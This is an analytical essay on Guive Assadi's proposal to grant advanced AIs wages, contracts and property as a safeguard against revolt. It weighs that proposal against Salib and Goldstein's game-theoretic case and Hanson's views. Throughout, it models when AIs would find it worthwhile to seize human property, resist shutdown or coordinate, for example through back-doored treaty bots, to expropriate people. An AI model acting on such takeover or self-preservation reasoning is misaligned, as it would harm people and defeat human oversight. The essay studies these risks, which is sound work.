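# Guive Assadi on AI property rights and the political economy of advanced AI

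## Guive Assadi and the rights he would give AI systems

Guive Assadi is a writer on artificial intelligence and the long-term future. He wants advanced AI systems to have legal rights to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own assets such as shares or land. His main reason is human safety. In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay published on his blog in late 2025 and last edited on 3 January 2026, he argues that an AI with wages and savings would have a stake in the legal order that protects them, and so would have reason not to rob or kill the people who live under the same order. Nobody has tried this, so his evidence is mostly economic reasoning and historical analogy.

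The essay responds to the fear that AI systems might revolt against people. Companies train AI systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, and no known method guarantees that a finished system will have the goals its makers intended. Making a system's goals and conduct match those intentions is the problem of alignment, and a system whose goals differ is misaligned. A misaligned chatbot is mostly a nuisance, but a misaligned system that could plan for months and run laboratories or weapons might revolt, either because people could switch it off or because they own land, chips and power stations that it could use for its own goals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein cite a 2023 survey in which thousands of AI researchers estimated about a 19 percent chance that humans would lose control of advanced AI, resulting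 in extinction or something similarly bad.

The usual remedies give the AI better goals or keep it under tighter control. Assadi instead asks what would happen if its goals stayed the same but it had more to lose. He most wants to prevent total expropriation, which means taking all of someone's property, by force or by law, without fair payment.

### From history to Mechanize

Assadi took a bachelor's degree at Berkeley and a master's in history at Cambridge, according to a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*. At the time of the interview, he was a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, where he tried to clarify and rank the risks that new technologies might pose. He had just written a paper on futures that competition produces but almost nobody would have chosen. He has continued this line of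 work with "Beyond Existential Risk", written with the philosopher William MacAskill and published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI.

By February 2026 Assadi was chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to the leading AI labs. These environments simulate office work. The lab gives a model a task in the environment, such as debugging an application or adding a feature to a program, and the model learns from a grade on the result. Mechanize's stated long-term goal is to enable "the automation of all valuable work in the ...".

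Assadi may no longer work for Mechanize. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE published *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026), and such a deal could move Mechanize's staff to Google.

He therefore had a commercial interest in AI progress when he argued for these rights. Mechanize makes its money from labs that want more capable models, and it hopes to help build the fully automated economy described in his essay. His proposal might not benefit those labs, though, because an AI that can demand wages would cost them more.

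### What AIs would own and what people would keep

Assadi gave his fullest list of rights in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. An AI would have the right to earn wages, and nobody could force it to do a task. It could hold any kind of property that a human can (he mentioned stocks, land and bonds) and make contracts in general, but the list does not include the right to vote.

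Under Assadi's proposal, people could no longer own AIs, but they could still own the companies that make them, the firms that supply those companies with data and computing power, businesses that have nothing to do with AI, and land. He compares this to the abolition of slavery, after which people could no longer own slaves but could still own other kinds of property. He is also open to a compromise in which the company that built an AI keeps a share in it or takes a fixed part of its wages.

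Filan then described the future he took Assadi to have in mind, and Assadi agreed. For some decades, AIs are better than people at some jobs and worse at others, so the two work together and AIs gradually become part of the human property system. By about 2100, AIs do all the work. Humans have become rentiers, who live on income from the land and companies they own and buy what the AIs make. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property regardless of the law, because they will earn higher wages than humans and invest them. The human share might therefore be small, but it could still buy a great deal if the economy has grown enough.

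Assadi does not spell out whether anyone may delete an AI, though presumably nobody may if nobody owns it. He also does not say whether a company could keep retraining an AI that already has savings. These questions matter to his argument because an AI whose maker can wipe it at will has a less secure hold on its shares and land, and so has less to lose in a revolt.

In the first version of the essay, Assadi called property rights the best way to reduce the risk of a violent uprising. He changed this to "a good way" after a reader objected that the essay did not compare property rights with any alternative, though he still believes the stronger claim.

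### Which AIs would qualify

Assadi would not give property rights to the AI systems of early 2026. He said such rights made no sense for Claude 4.5 Opus, a model from Anthropic. He has in mind AIs with "persistent desires across various contexts", or at least a fairly consistent set of goals.

A context is the material a model has before it at one time, usually a single conversation or task. When a new context begins, the model usually starts afresh unless someone gives it notes. This matters for ownership because savings are worth having only to someone who will still want things later, and a threat to next year's income cannot deter a system that has no plans for next year. Assadi said later in the interview that the AI also has to value something it can buy.

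An AI would not need good character to qualify for these rights. Assadi thinks even the paperclip maximiser, a standard example in writing on AI risk, could live under property law well enough. This is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and it could work, invest and spend its money on them. He rules out bargaining only with goals like those of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer, where harming people is the goal itself.

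Assadi does not offer a test for whether an AI meets his criterion, which concerns the persistence of goals. Anthropic has announced more capable models since he spoke, but a model can become much better at its work without meeting that criterion. He also does not say how to count AIs. He asked Filan to imagine Claude as an agent with a job and a bank account, along with millions of other Claudes, which raises the question of whether a million copies of one model would have a million accounts or one. Filan had already discussed with Salib how to tell one AI from another, in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). Assadi would need some answer to this problem before a court could enforce a contract with an AI, let alone a debt.

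### Welfare and moral status

Assadi's case for AI rights depends on AI systems' goals, not on whether they can feel anything, and he claims that granting these rights would leave fewer people dead or dispossessed. In the essay and the interview with Filan, he takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious or whether making them work without pay would wrong them. When he and Filan discussed strong AIs killing weaker ones for their hardware, Assadi said the two of them were "just discussing the political economy" and were not calling it fair.

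Assadi writes that AIs without rights might revolt "because they are enslaved", and that such an AI has nothing to lose but its chains. He uses the comparison with slavery to make a strategic argument. Slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, and he would rather not give AIs the same cause to revolt. One could accept this argument and still believe that AIs have no inner life. But many readers will take the word "enslaved" as a moral claim, which he does not defend.

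Assadi does not base his case for property rights on consciousness, but he does think that consciousness in machines could matter a great deal. In the 2023 conversation with Hear This Idea, he discussed digital minds that compete for work, and took up the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that consciousness might turn out to be a useless burden for them and disappear. Assadi said that a future with nobody there to experience it would have lost much of its value. He is also concerned about animals, and told Filan that farmed pigs are undergoing a "massive atrocity".

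Assadi also admires Claude. He writes that he cannot name one politician whose verbal moral reasoning seems to him as good as Claude's, and that the values of most of the leading models are much closer to his own than the average human's are. He told AXRP that Claude has a kind of love of humans, and he mentioned two further posts, one that treats Claude as "basically a member of our social community" and another related to character training, the stage at which a company shapes a model's personality. In the essay, his remarks support the point that present AIs do not form an alien, hostile culture. They concern Claude's behavior and reasoning and the danger to humans, and they leave open whether Claude has any interests that a law could protect.

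Filan objected that Claude's affection for people is little evidence about rival models such as Grok or Gemini, and Assadi agreed that this was a fair point about forecasting. Despite his praise for Claude, Assadi also suspects that it is more hostile to China than is safe. He said that an AI that cared only about money for paperclips might be less likely to start a world war.

### Hanson, Salib and Goldstein

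Assadi refers readers to "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson had attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the larger point. Someone who has to move to another country, he wrote, chooses it by whether a newcomer can prosper there and whether the law keeps theft and violence in check, not by how its people answer surveys about their values.

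Hanson applied this to two periods. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, because they will be trading partners. Once robots are far ahead, humans are like people choosing a country to retire to, who have few skills to sell and mostly need their property rights respected. He thought humans could expect this respect if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with humans. In a follow-up on Overcoming Bias, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he added the condition that robots gain power gradually and peacefully, and stay well integrated into society. Robots would then have no more reason to exterminate people than people now have to exterminate retirees.

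Much of Assadi's picture is already here, including the humans who live off their holdings. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, raised a good objection: trading with a powerful AI is much worse than having one that actually wants you to get what you want. That seems right, but it doesn't address what to do if nobody can reliably build such an AI, or if its successors turn out differently. In those cases, people would have to rely on law.

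Salib and Goldstein reach a similar proposal using game theory. They begin with current law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company would do better with a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 percent, so it has a strong reason to switch the first AI off or reprogram it. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to strike early. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

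Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, since it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough on its own. Humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AIs grew more capable, and it benefits one side only at the other's expense. A peace treaty between humans and AIs fails because there would be nobody left to sue after a breach.

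Salib and Goldstein's answer is for humans and AIs to make many small trades. A human might supply computing power, for instance, in exchange for a cure for a disease. Each trade leaves both sides a little richer, and the expected value of future trades outweighs what either could gain by attacking now. To trade this way, an AI needs the rights to make contracts, keep what it earns, and sue those who harm it, all of which corporations have. Salib and Goldstein think AIs probably don't need political rights, and like Assadi they set consciousness aside, partly to avoid hard problems in metaethics and neuroscience. They add that a court can fine an AI that has wealth.

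Assadi names two differences between Salib and Goldstein's proposal and his own. One is that they take the AI's degree of misalignment as given and look for a way to live with it, whereas Assadi thinks the rights themselves would improve alignment. He reasons that a company could recover its training costs only from an AI that chose to hand over its wages, so the company would have to work harder to build an AI that would make that choice.

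The other concerns human labour. Salib and Goldstein's case depends on humans having something to sell, and they use the principle of comparative advantage to argue that human work could keep some value even after AIs are better at all of it. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 for an hour of drug design and would need an hour to inspect a data centre. If a person will do the inspection for $200, even taking all day, the AI is $800 better off hiring the person. This works only while AI time is scarce, because if running another copy of the AI for that hour costs less than $200, the copy will get the job.

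Assadi does not assume that AIs will want to hire humans for anything. An AI that kills its human workers loses their work, but one that kills the owners of a data centre may still have the data centre. Once people live entirely on what they own, the value of trading with them therefore no longer protects them by itself, and Assadi has to rely on the effect that seizing human property would have on the AIs' own property as the deterrent. This separates his proposal from Salib and Goldstein's, although the gap may look narrower than he makes it because the computing power in their own example is property, not labour, and rentiers could go on supplying it.

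## Why AIs that own property might respect human property

Assadi's deterrent works only if AIs believe that seizing human property would put their own property at risk. His argument for this starts with the purpose of property.

Assadi told AXRP that property serves two purposes. It settles who may use what, so nobody has to go door to door each night looking for an empty house. It also gives people a reason to make an effort. Someone who owns a restaurant and keeps the profit will clean the floors, but might not bother if somebody could take the restaurant tomorrow.

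Assadi calls the security of property a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. In Britain, for example, each driver keeps left because the others do. An AI that wanted a new rule about who owns what would need many other AIs to expect the same rule at the same time. He therefore thinks human property could be safe even if AIs neither liked nor feared people and did not trade with them.

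Assadi's example is Alaska, which has about $1 trillion in wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war against them. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks nobody tries this mainly because every other property owner in the country would wonder who was next. People would then work and invest less, leaving less for the winners to buy with what they had taken.

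The Alaska example is hypothetical, as Assadi pointed out, and it cannot show how much of the restraint comes from this fear. Filan noted that Alaskans would put up some fight, and that people in other states are in much the same position as Alaskans. An AI in 2100, however, would be in a different position from a human who lives on dividends.

Assadi expects AIs that own property to have reason to respect human property. If a group of AIs seized everything people own, the other AIs would learn that a strong enough group could take their property too. They would then have less reason to save or build, which would leave even the AIs that did the seizing in a poorer economy. Even a paperclip maximiser, which would prefer to own the whole world, would have to weigh a revolt that might fail against the paperclips it could buy each year with its wages and investment income. Assadi thinks it would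 often choose to work if there were many AIs and none could win alone.

Assadi also draws on Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote "First they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and became a dissident only when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that people protect themselves by not violating the rights of others. But the point of the poem is that Niemöller learned this late, and the deterrent works only on AIs that see the danger sooner than he did.

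Assadi argues that respect for property does not come from instinct, so AIs would not need human instincts to have it. Hunter-gatherer bands made good hunters share their kills, and ridiculed, shunned or sometimes murdered those who refused. This suggests that property rules depend on circumstances, but also that they can change. The bands shared food partly because hunting is unpredictable, and an economy run by AIs might favour a rule that nobody has thought of yet.

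### What happened under War Communism

Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' economic policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. They nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants, banned private trade and moved towards abolishing money. In the interview, Assadi said that both total industrial output and heavy industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people.

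The output figures are fairly well supported. Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed Russia's national income for these years in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*. The table gives their estimates for the territory that became the Soviet Union, as percentages of the 1913 level.

| | 1917 | 1919 | 1921 | Fall from 1917 to 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 17 | 16 | 78% |
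| Small-scale industry | 78 | 49 | 49 | 37% |
| Agriculture | 80 | 53 | 45 | 44% |
| National income per head | 77 | 41 | 37 | 51% |

The cause of the economic damage is harder to establish, because Russia was also fighting a civil war, prices were rising by more than 20 percent a month, and Germany had seized Ukraine, which had grown two-fifths of the 1913 grain harvest. Bad weather then ruined the harvest of 1921. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, presents War Communism as the result of armed rebellion and near-total international isolation. War alone can also do enormous damage. Markevich and Harrison note that production fell by half on the Confederate side of the American Civil War.

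Even so, they judge that confiscation did more harm than the fighting. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the Red and White armies fought their heaviest battles, and the losses were worst in the sectors that the state nationalised early. In a later chapter in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, Harrison and Markevich (2012) compare provinces with and without fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants cut their sowings by a fifth where there was fighting and by 12 percent where there was none. On those figures, more than half of the drop would have happened without any fighting nearby, although the war also affected the peaceful provinces, because factories had little to sell them in exchange for grain. They conclude that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the disruption, but note that there is still no definitive study of the subject.

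They also reject the idea that the war forced the policy on the Bolsheviks. In the spring of 1918, Lenin believed the civil war was already over and recommended much the same measures for peacetime. The government tightened them in 1920 as the fighting died down.

Assadi can reasonably use War Communism to show that mass confiscation wrecks an economy. It is much less clear that the example shows what would happen if AIs robbed human rentiers, because most of the damage came from robbing people who were working. Peasants had no reason to grow a surplus once the state took it and gave them almost nothing in return. The seizure of the aristocracy's estates at the start of the revolution is the closer parallel. Peasant communities took most of that land themselves, and the Bolsheviks gained some of their loyalty by allowing it.

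Later events support Assadi's argument, though. The state took over the banks in January 1918 and large industry that June, and by November 1920 it owned even workshops with one or two workers. It also soon took grain from the peasants who had gained the landlords' fields. People who felt safe when the landlords lost their land were wrong, and an AI that knew this history might be slower to support a first seizure.

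### A rule that only the productive keep their property

Filan's main objection was that the humans in Assadi's scenario for 2100 do nothing the AIs need. Secure property is useful because it gets owners to work and invest, but robbing people who do no work doesn't reduce the amount of work done. The AIs could adopt the rule that producers keep their property and everyone else loses it, and a working AI could support this rule without feeling threatened.

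Assadi argued that a working AI would not keep working forever. He imagined three types of AI, A, B and C, from weakest to strongest. Type A works for some years and saves, until newer models make it useless and leave it in the same position as humans. Types B and C can expect the same once something better arrives. He said a norm of "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" is therefore bad for anyone who plans to retire.

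This is his best answer, but it depends on AI progress continuing long after it has made human workers obsolete. Filan found that plausible but said improvements might eventually run out. Assadi said that even then, an AI could become obsolete because tastes or ways of organising companies had changed. The answer also depends on AIs being replaced rather than upgraded, because an AI that receives every improvement never has to live on its savings. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded as well. Filan thought this would be harder, since engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade and nobody designed the brain that way.

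A more carefully drawn rule would be harder for Assadi to answer. AIs could agree that anyone keeps what they earned by working in the AI economy, which would protect retired AIs but not most humans. Assadi could reply that AIs will have bought much of their land and shares from people, and that once courts start examining where titles came from, no owner can be sure what they will find. That would give AIs some reason to leave old titles alone, but they could still adopt the narrower rule.

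AIs with influence over the law could also raise taxes on land and savings instead of seizing property openly. If human holdings earned 5 percent a year and the tax took 6 percent of their value, people would get steadily poorer even if they spent nothing, while a working AI could pay the tax from its wages. This would be legal and wouldn't alarm the markets. Assadi's reply about obsolescence still helps, because AIs that expected to live on savings would have reason to oppose the tax, but fear of a sudden collapse would not deter AIs from raising it.

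Filan also doubted that people act on the fear of setting a bad example. Humans kill pigs even though AIs might someday treat humans the same way, and he thought vegetarians were a minority even among people who work on AI risk. Assadi answered that pigs do not observe any rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will know that later AIs will follow them. His second point is reasonable for the general public, but people who work on AI risk have thought a great deal about future AIs and, if Filan is right, mostly still eat meat.

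### If the strongest AIs could not become obsolete

Assadi and Filan then discussed a case in which the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. The strongest AIs could take human property without losing any human labour, and they would not fear losing their own property next, because nobody could take it.

But the weaker AIs now have good reason to think their own savings are in danger. Assadi suggested that they might go on strike, or refuse to work for the same wages. The second is more convincing, because a strike needs organisation and each weak AI would gain by working while the others stayed out. An AI that expects to lose its savings can ask for more pay on its own. If a quarter of the weaker AIs' work stopped, total output would fall by 10 percent, and the strong AIs would have to weigh that loss against whatever they took from the humans.

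Filan pointed out that the strong AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Conquerors have never been able to do this. If the other 49 states took Alaska, for example, they could not fill it with copies of their best workers. An AI that could replace strikers with copies of itself would lose much less from a strike, and it might even welcome an excuse to replace them.

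Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so weak AIs that expected to lose everything might blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought that owners would guard computers better as they became more valuable. Assadi doubted this, because people take less care of each computer now than they did when one filled a locked room. He said he had dropped his own laptop many times. They agreed that the question was open. The laptop is poor evidence, since the computers in this scenario would run most of the economy.

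Assadi's other answer was that small models might always be the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so strong AIs that destroyed the current ones would have to build more. Filan accepted this. The need for small models does limit what strong AIs would gain from copying themselves, but it gives the existing small models little protection, because the strong AIs could keep what they had taken and build replacements that started with no savings.

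### When seizure would pay

A small model makes the disagreement easier to see. It is the writer's own, not Assadi's, and the numbers are only illustrative. Let G be the value of the human property that a group of AIs could take, F the cost of using force, p the chance that the property norm then collapses, and L what the group would lose in a collapse. Seizure pays only if

G > F + p × L.

Suppose the world's wealth is 100 units, of which humans own 10 and AIs own 90. Using force costs 1 unit. A collapse halves the value of what AIs already own, much as Russian income per head fell by roughly half between 1917 and 1921.

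| Who seizes | G | F | p | L | F + p × L | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AIs together | 10 | 1 | 30% | 45 | 14.5 | No |
| All AIs together | 10 | 1 | 10% | 45 | 5.5 | Yes |
| AIs that own 30 of the 90 units | 10 | 1 | 30% | 15 | 5.5 | Yes |

For all AIs acting together, seizure becomes worthwhile once p, the chance of collapse, drops below 20 percent. War Communism gives some idea of L, but it provides little evidence about p when the victims do no work, and Assadi and Filan disagree about p in that case. Filan's rule that only the productive keep their property is a way of making p small. Assadi's replies about obsolescence and strikes are reasons to think it would stay large.

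The cost of force, F, might be higher than 1. Assadi noted that insurgents often do a lot of damage to a much stronger enemy. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' possessions are, the more there is for people to destroy, though the AIs might also guard them better. Assadi did not want to rely much on this argument, and he is probably right, because F is likely to fall as AIs pull further ahead of humans.

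The last row of the table is more worrying for him. A group with a third of the AIs' wealth would keep everything it took from the humans but suffer only a third of the AIs' losses in a collapse, so it could gain even when AIs as a whole would lose. The remaining AIs, which own 60 units, would gain nothing and have an expected loss of 9 units, so they would have good reason to stop the seizure if they could.

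### One seizure leading to others

Filan also worried that seizing human property might look slightly tempting to AIs even if it is irrational for every one of them. Each might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying it, and once one had done it, the others would have less reason to hold back. He did not say how many AIs he had in mind, but if there were 200, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance of trying, the probability that at least one would try is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

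Assadi called this "somewhat concerning" but replied that AIs might police one another, because each would lose if the whole system collapsed. If they stopped nine attempts out of ten, the chance that at least one succeeded would fall to about 10 percent. Filan countered that some actors are too powerful to police, citing Andrew Jackson, who as president broke the government's treaties with Native American tribes.

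The 63 percent figure also depends on the AIs deciding independently, which copies of one model might not do. If all 200 were copies that always made the same choice, the chance of an attempt would be only 0.5 percent. But any attempt would involve all 200, leaving none to police it.

Assadi's deterrent and Filan's chain reaction both depend on how easily the norm against seizing property breaks. If one seizure could bring down the whole system, each AI has a strong reason not to be the first, but a single reckless AI could ruin everyone. If the norm can survive a seizure, as human property law survives burglary, a thief has little reason to fear a general collapse, so other AIs have to catch and punish it. Assadi mentions policing only briefly, but his argument needs it in both cases. He would have to explain why AIs would pay to protect humans when each would rather let the others pay.

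### Rights and the line between humans and AIs

AIs could also settle on a rule that all AIs keep their property and all humans lose theirs. This rule is very simple, and nobody would have to decide who counts as productive.

Assadi does not think a dividing line alone is enough to start a war. People can divide the world in countless ways, and most of these divisions never lead to fighting, let alone extermination. He attributes wars of extermination mainly to irrational ideology, as in the Holocaust, or to groups carrying out threats they first made as a deterrent. He also asks why all AIs would be on one side and all humans on the other, when mixed groups could just as easily compete with one another.

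Assadi makes an exception for a world in which AIs have no rights. All AIs would then share a grievance against all humans, whatever else the AIs disagreed about, and an alliance of AIs would be the obvious one to form. Salib and Goldstein give this some support, because in their prisoner's dilemma current law gives humans and AIs a reason to attack each other. Assadi's evidence is the Haitian massacre of 1804, which Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered against all the French in the country, and the Third Servile War, the revolt led by Spartacus. Assadi says that slaves crucified captured Roman citizens in that war.

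These cases show that people can choose whom to kill by the divisions slavery created, regardless of what each victim had done. Two revolts chosen for their violence cannot show how often this happens, and Assadi does not compare them with places where slaves gained their freedom before any revolt. That comparison would matter more because he wants to know whether granting rights early prevents a massacre. Grievances can also persist after slavery ends, as in Haiti, where the killings came after the former slaves had won the war and declared independence.

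Property rights would remove one thing that sets all AIs against all humans, but by 2100 there could be another, a division between AIs who do all the work and humans who live on what they own. Assadi's point about obsolescence helps here too, because retired AIs would also live on what they own, so an attack on idle owners would hurt them as well. This would require many retired AIs with savings worth protecting by the time people stopped working. If the first AIs to take over human jobs were still employed then, humans would be the only idle owners.

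## Conditions under which the argument would fail

Fear of a general collapse in property rights can restrain an AI only while it depends on other AIs to keep working and investing. An AI that could make everything it wanted by itself would lose little if everyone else stopped. Assadi accepts this, writing that an AI would have no practical reason not to steal everything if it could kill all humans on its own and develop nanotechnology within three days. He said on the AXRP podcast that a united group of AIs would pose the same problem if it quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy.

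Assadi told Filan that property rights could not solve the case of a single AI pulling ahead fast. He liked Gabriel Weil's idea of punitive damages for companies that come close to causing this. He thought that one AI pulling ahead slowly, or twenty pulling ahead fast, would be less bad, but still worse than gradual progress by many AIs.

### Takeoff on a fixed stock of chips

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect a fast takeoff usually think AIs will improve AI software, which will make them better at improving it further. If this feedback loop kept accelerating while the stock of chips stayed fixed, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

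Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth modelled this loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Whether progress runs away depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a given set of chips can do.

Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed set of chips. If r is 1.5, doubling the total research ever done makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same chips do research 2.8 times as fast. The next doubling needs twice as much research but takes only 71 percent as long. If r is 0.5, research speeds up only 1.4 times, and the next doubling takes 41 percent longer. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. The table shows this for a first doubling of six months, an illustrative figure.

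| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

With r at 1.5, the whole endless series would fit into 21 months on paper, though physical limits would stop it first.

Assadi finds the estimates of r very noisy. The one he trusts most is also the lowest. It comes from computer chess, where researchers had a continuous record of changes to the Stockfish program. Other estimates use rough measures of effort, such as the number of computer science degrees that British universities award. Outside AI, r is usually below 1 where the data are good, as with soybean yields, although estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. He puts the chance that r has been above 1 in recent AI history at perhaps 50 percent.

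Yet he gives a software intelligence explosion only a 5–10 percent chance. Recent progress came with growing amounts of chips and data. An explosion would leave no time to build many new chips, and the AIs would have to produce all their own data. An AI shut in a data centre can learn more about chess by playing against itself, but it can't learn geography that way. His two figures imply that even if r has been above 1, he sees only about a 10–20 percent chance that it would stay there without many new chips or outside data.

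His point about chips has some support. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that whether chips prevent an explosion depends largely on how well extra AI researchers can substitute for extra chips. If they are poor substitutes, a fixed stock of chips limits useful research however many AIs are working. An explosion would then require returns so high that even a constant number of human researchers could start one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that no explosion is possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

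The evidence on data is harder to interpret. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better model designs 3.7-fold. This fits Assadi's view that data matters a great deal. But some of the gain from data came from better ways of extracting and filtering text, which AIs could keep improving without anyone writing anything new.

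Other forecasters are less sceptical. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the median AI researcher in one survey gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and his colleagues guess that such an explosion would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. These estimates concern different questions from Assadi's, so they don't directly contradict his 5–10 percent.

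### Faster progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

Assadi made his estimate before METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published new evidence in November 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up.

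A doubled pace does not show that r is above 1, because in Davidson and Eth's model a sudden jump in research effort speeds up progress whatever r is. If r is below 1, the speedup then fades as discoveries get harder. Anthropic was also adding chips and staff throughout, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to continue without more chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI help the doubled pace would require. Software is only one source of progress, so it would have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Software progress in turn depends on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 times because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Her estimate is close to the 12-fold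 speed-up that Anthropic staff report. On her account, AI help must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If r were above 1, it would grow fast enough to increase the pace further, even with a fixed supply of chips.

A less dramatic explanation, suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), is that Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models had a similar one-time speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding bears more directly on r, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

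METR's other evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. But loss also falls when a company uses more chips. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to do tasks.

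None of this determines the value of r, but 5–10 percent now looks low. AI already does a large share of the work that the feedback loop needs, and the outsiders who saw the most data found nothing about to stop it.

The evidence also weakens Assadi's case for gradual integration. He expects people and AIs to work together for a long time because their skills differ. For example, a model can solve olympiad problems and still struggle to book a flight. This is a good reason to expect the whole economy to automate slowly. But a software intelligence explosion requires AIs to be good at AI research, and they could be good at that long before they can do simple physical tasks like changing a light bulb.

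Even a fast takeoff does not have to produce a single winner. Several labs could go through it within months of one another, leaving many AIs with reason to fear theft. The protection this gave humans would depend on whether the AIs could agree to take human property without also taking one another's.

### AIs that coordinate better than people

Assadi concedes that AIs with no coordination problems would have no use for property rights. Some people expect AIs to have no such problems because they think irrationality is the main reason coordination fails. He responds that two problems from bargaining theory affect even fully rational parties.

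Private information can prevent AIs from reaching a deal even when both would gain from one. Suppose two AIs are planning to divide up human land. One has a secret cyberweapon and wants 70 percent because it would probably win a fight. The other thinks they are evenly matched and offers half. The stronger AI could prove its strength by revealing the weapon, but its rival could then build a defence, so they may fail to agree.

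AIs that plan to divide humans' property among themselves also face a commitment problem. Once the humans are gone, a stronger AI may be able to take a weaker one's share too. The weaker AI has little reason to trust a promise not to do so if nobody can enforce it, so it may prefer to leave the humans alone.

AIs might solve the commitment problem by showing each other their code, but Assadi doubts it because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs could also jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect the bot. Humans would probably be the less sophisticated party. A treaty bot could therefore work well enough among AIs to let them rob humans safely, even though humans could not trust one built to protect them.

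Filan's most concrete suggestion was that AIs might run accurate simulations of one another. Assadi agreed that this would be useful. Before starting a business with someone, he would like to run a simulation of that person through a thousand scenarios to see whether they would commit fraud. He thought humans might take part too, through digital copies of their brains or models trained on human data. He was much more sceptical of acausal coordination, in which parties cooperate without communicating, between parties that know nothing about each other.

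Assadi makes a good case that coordination problems will not vanish. But by his own account, his argument also requires that AIs would lose more than they would gain by switching to a new property rule. If they could reassure one another that only humans would lose their property, AIs would lose less by switching, even if they still disagreed about everything else. Copies of one model might find it especially easy to reassure one another, since each has good evidence of what the others will do.

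### Ants, pigs and ice cream

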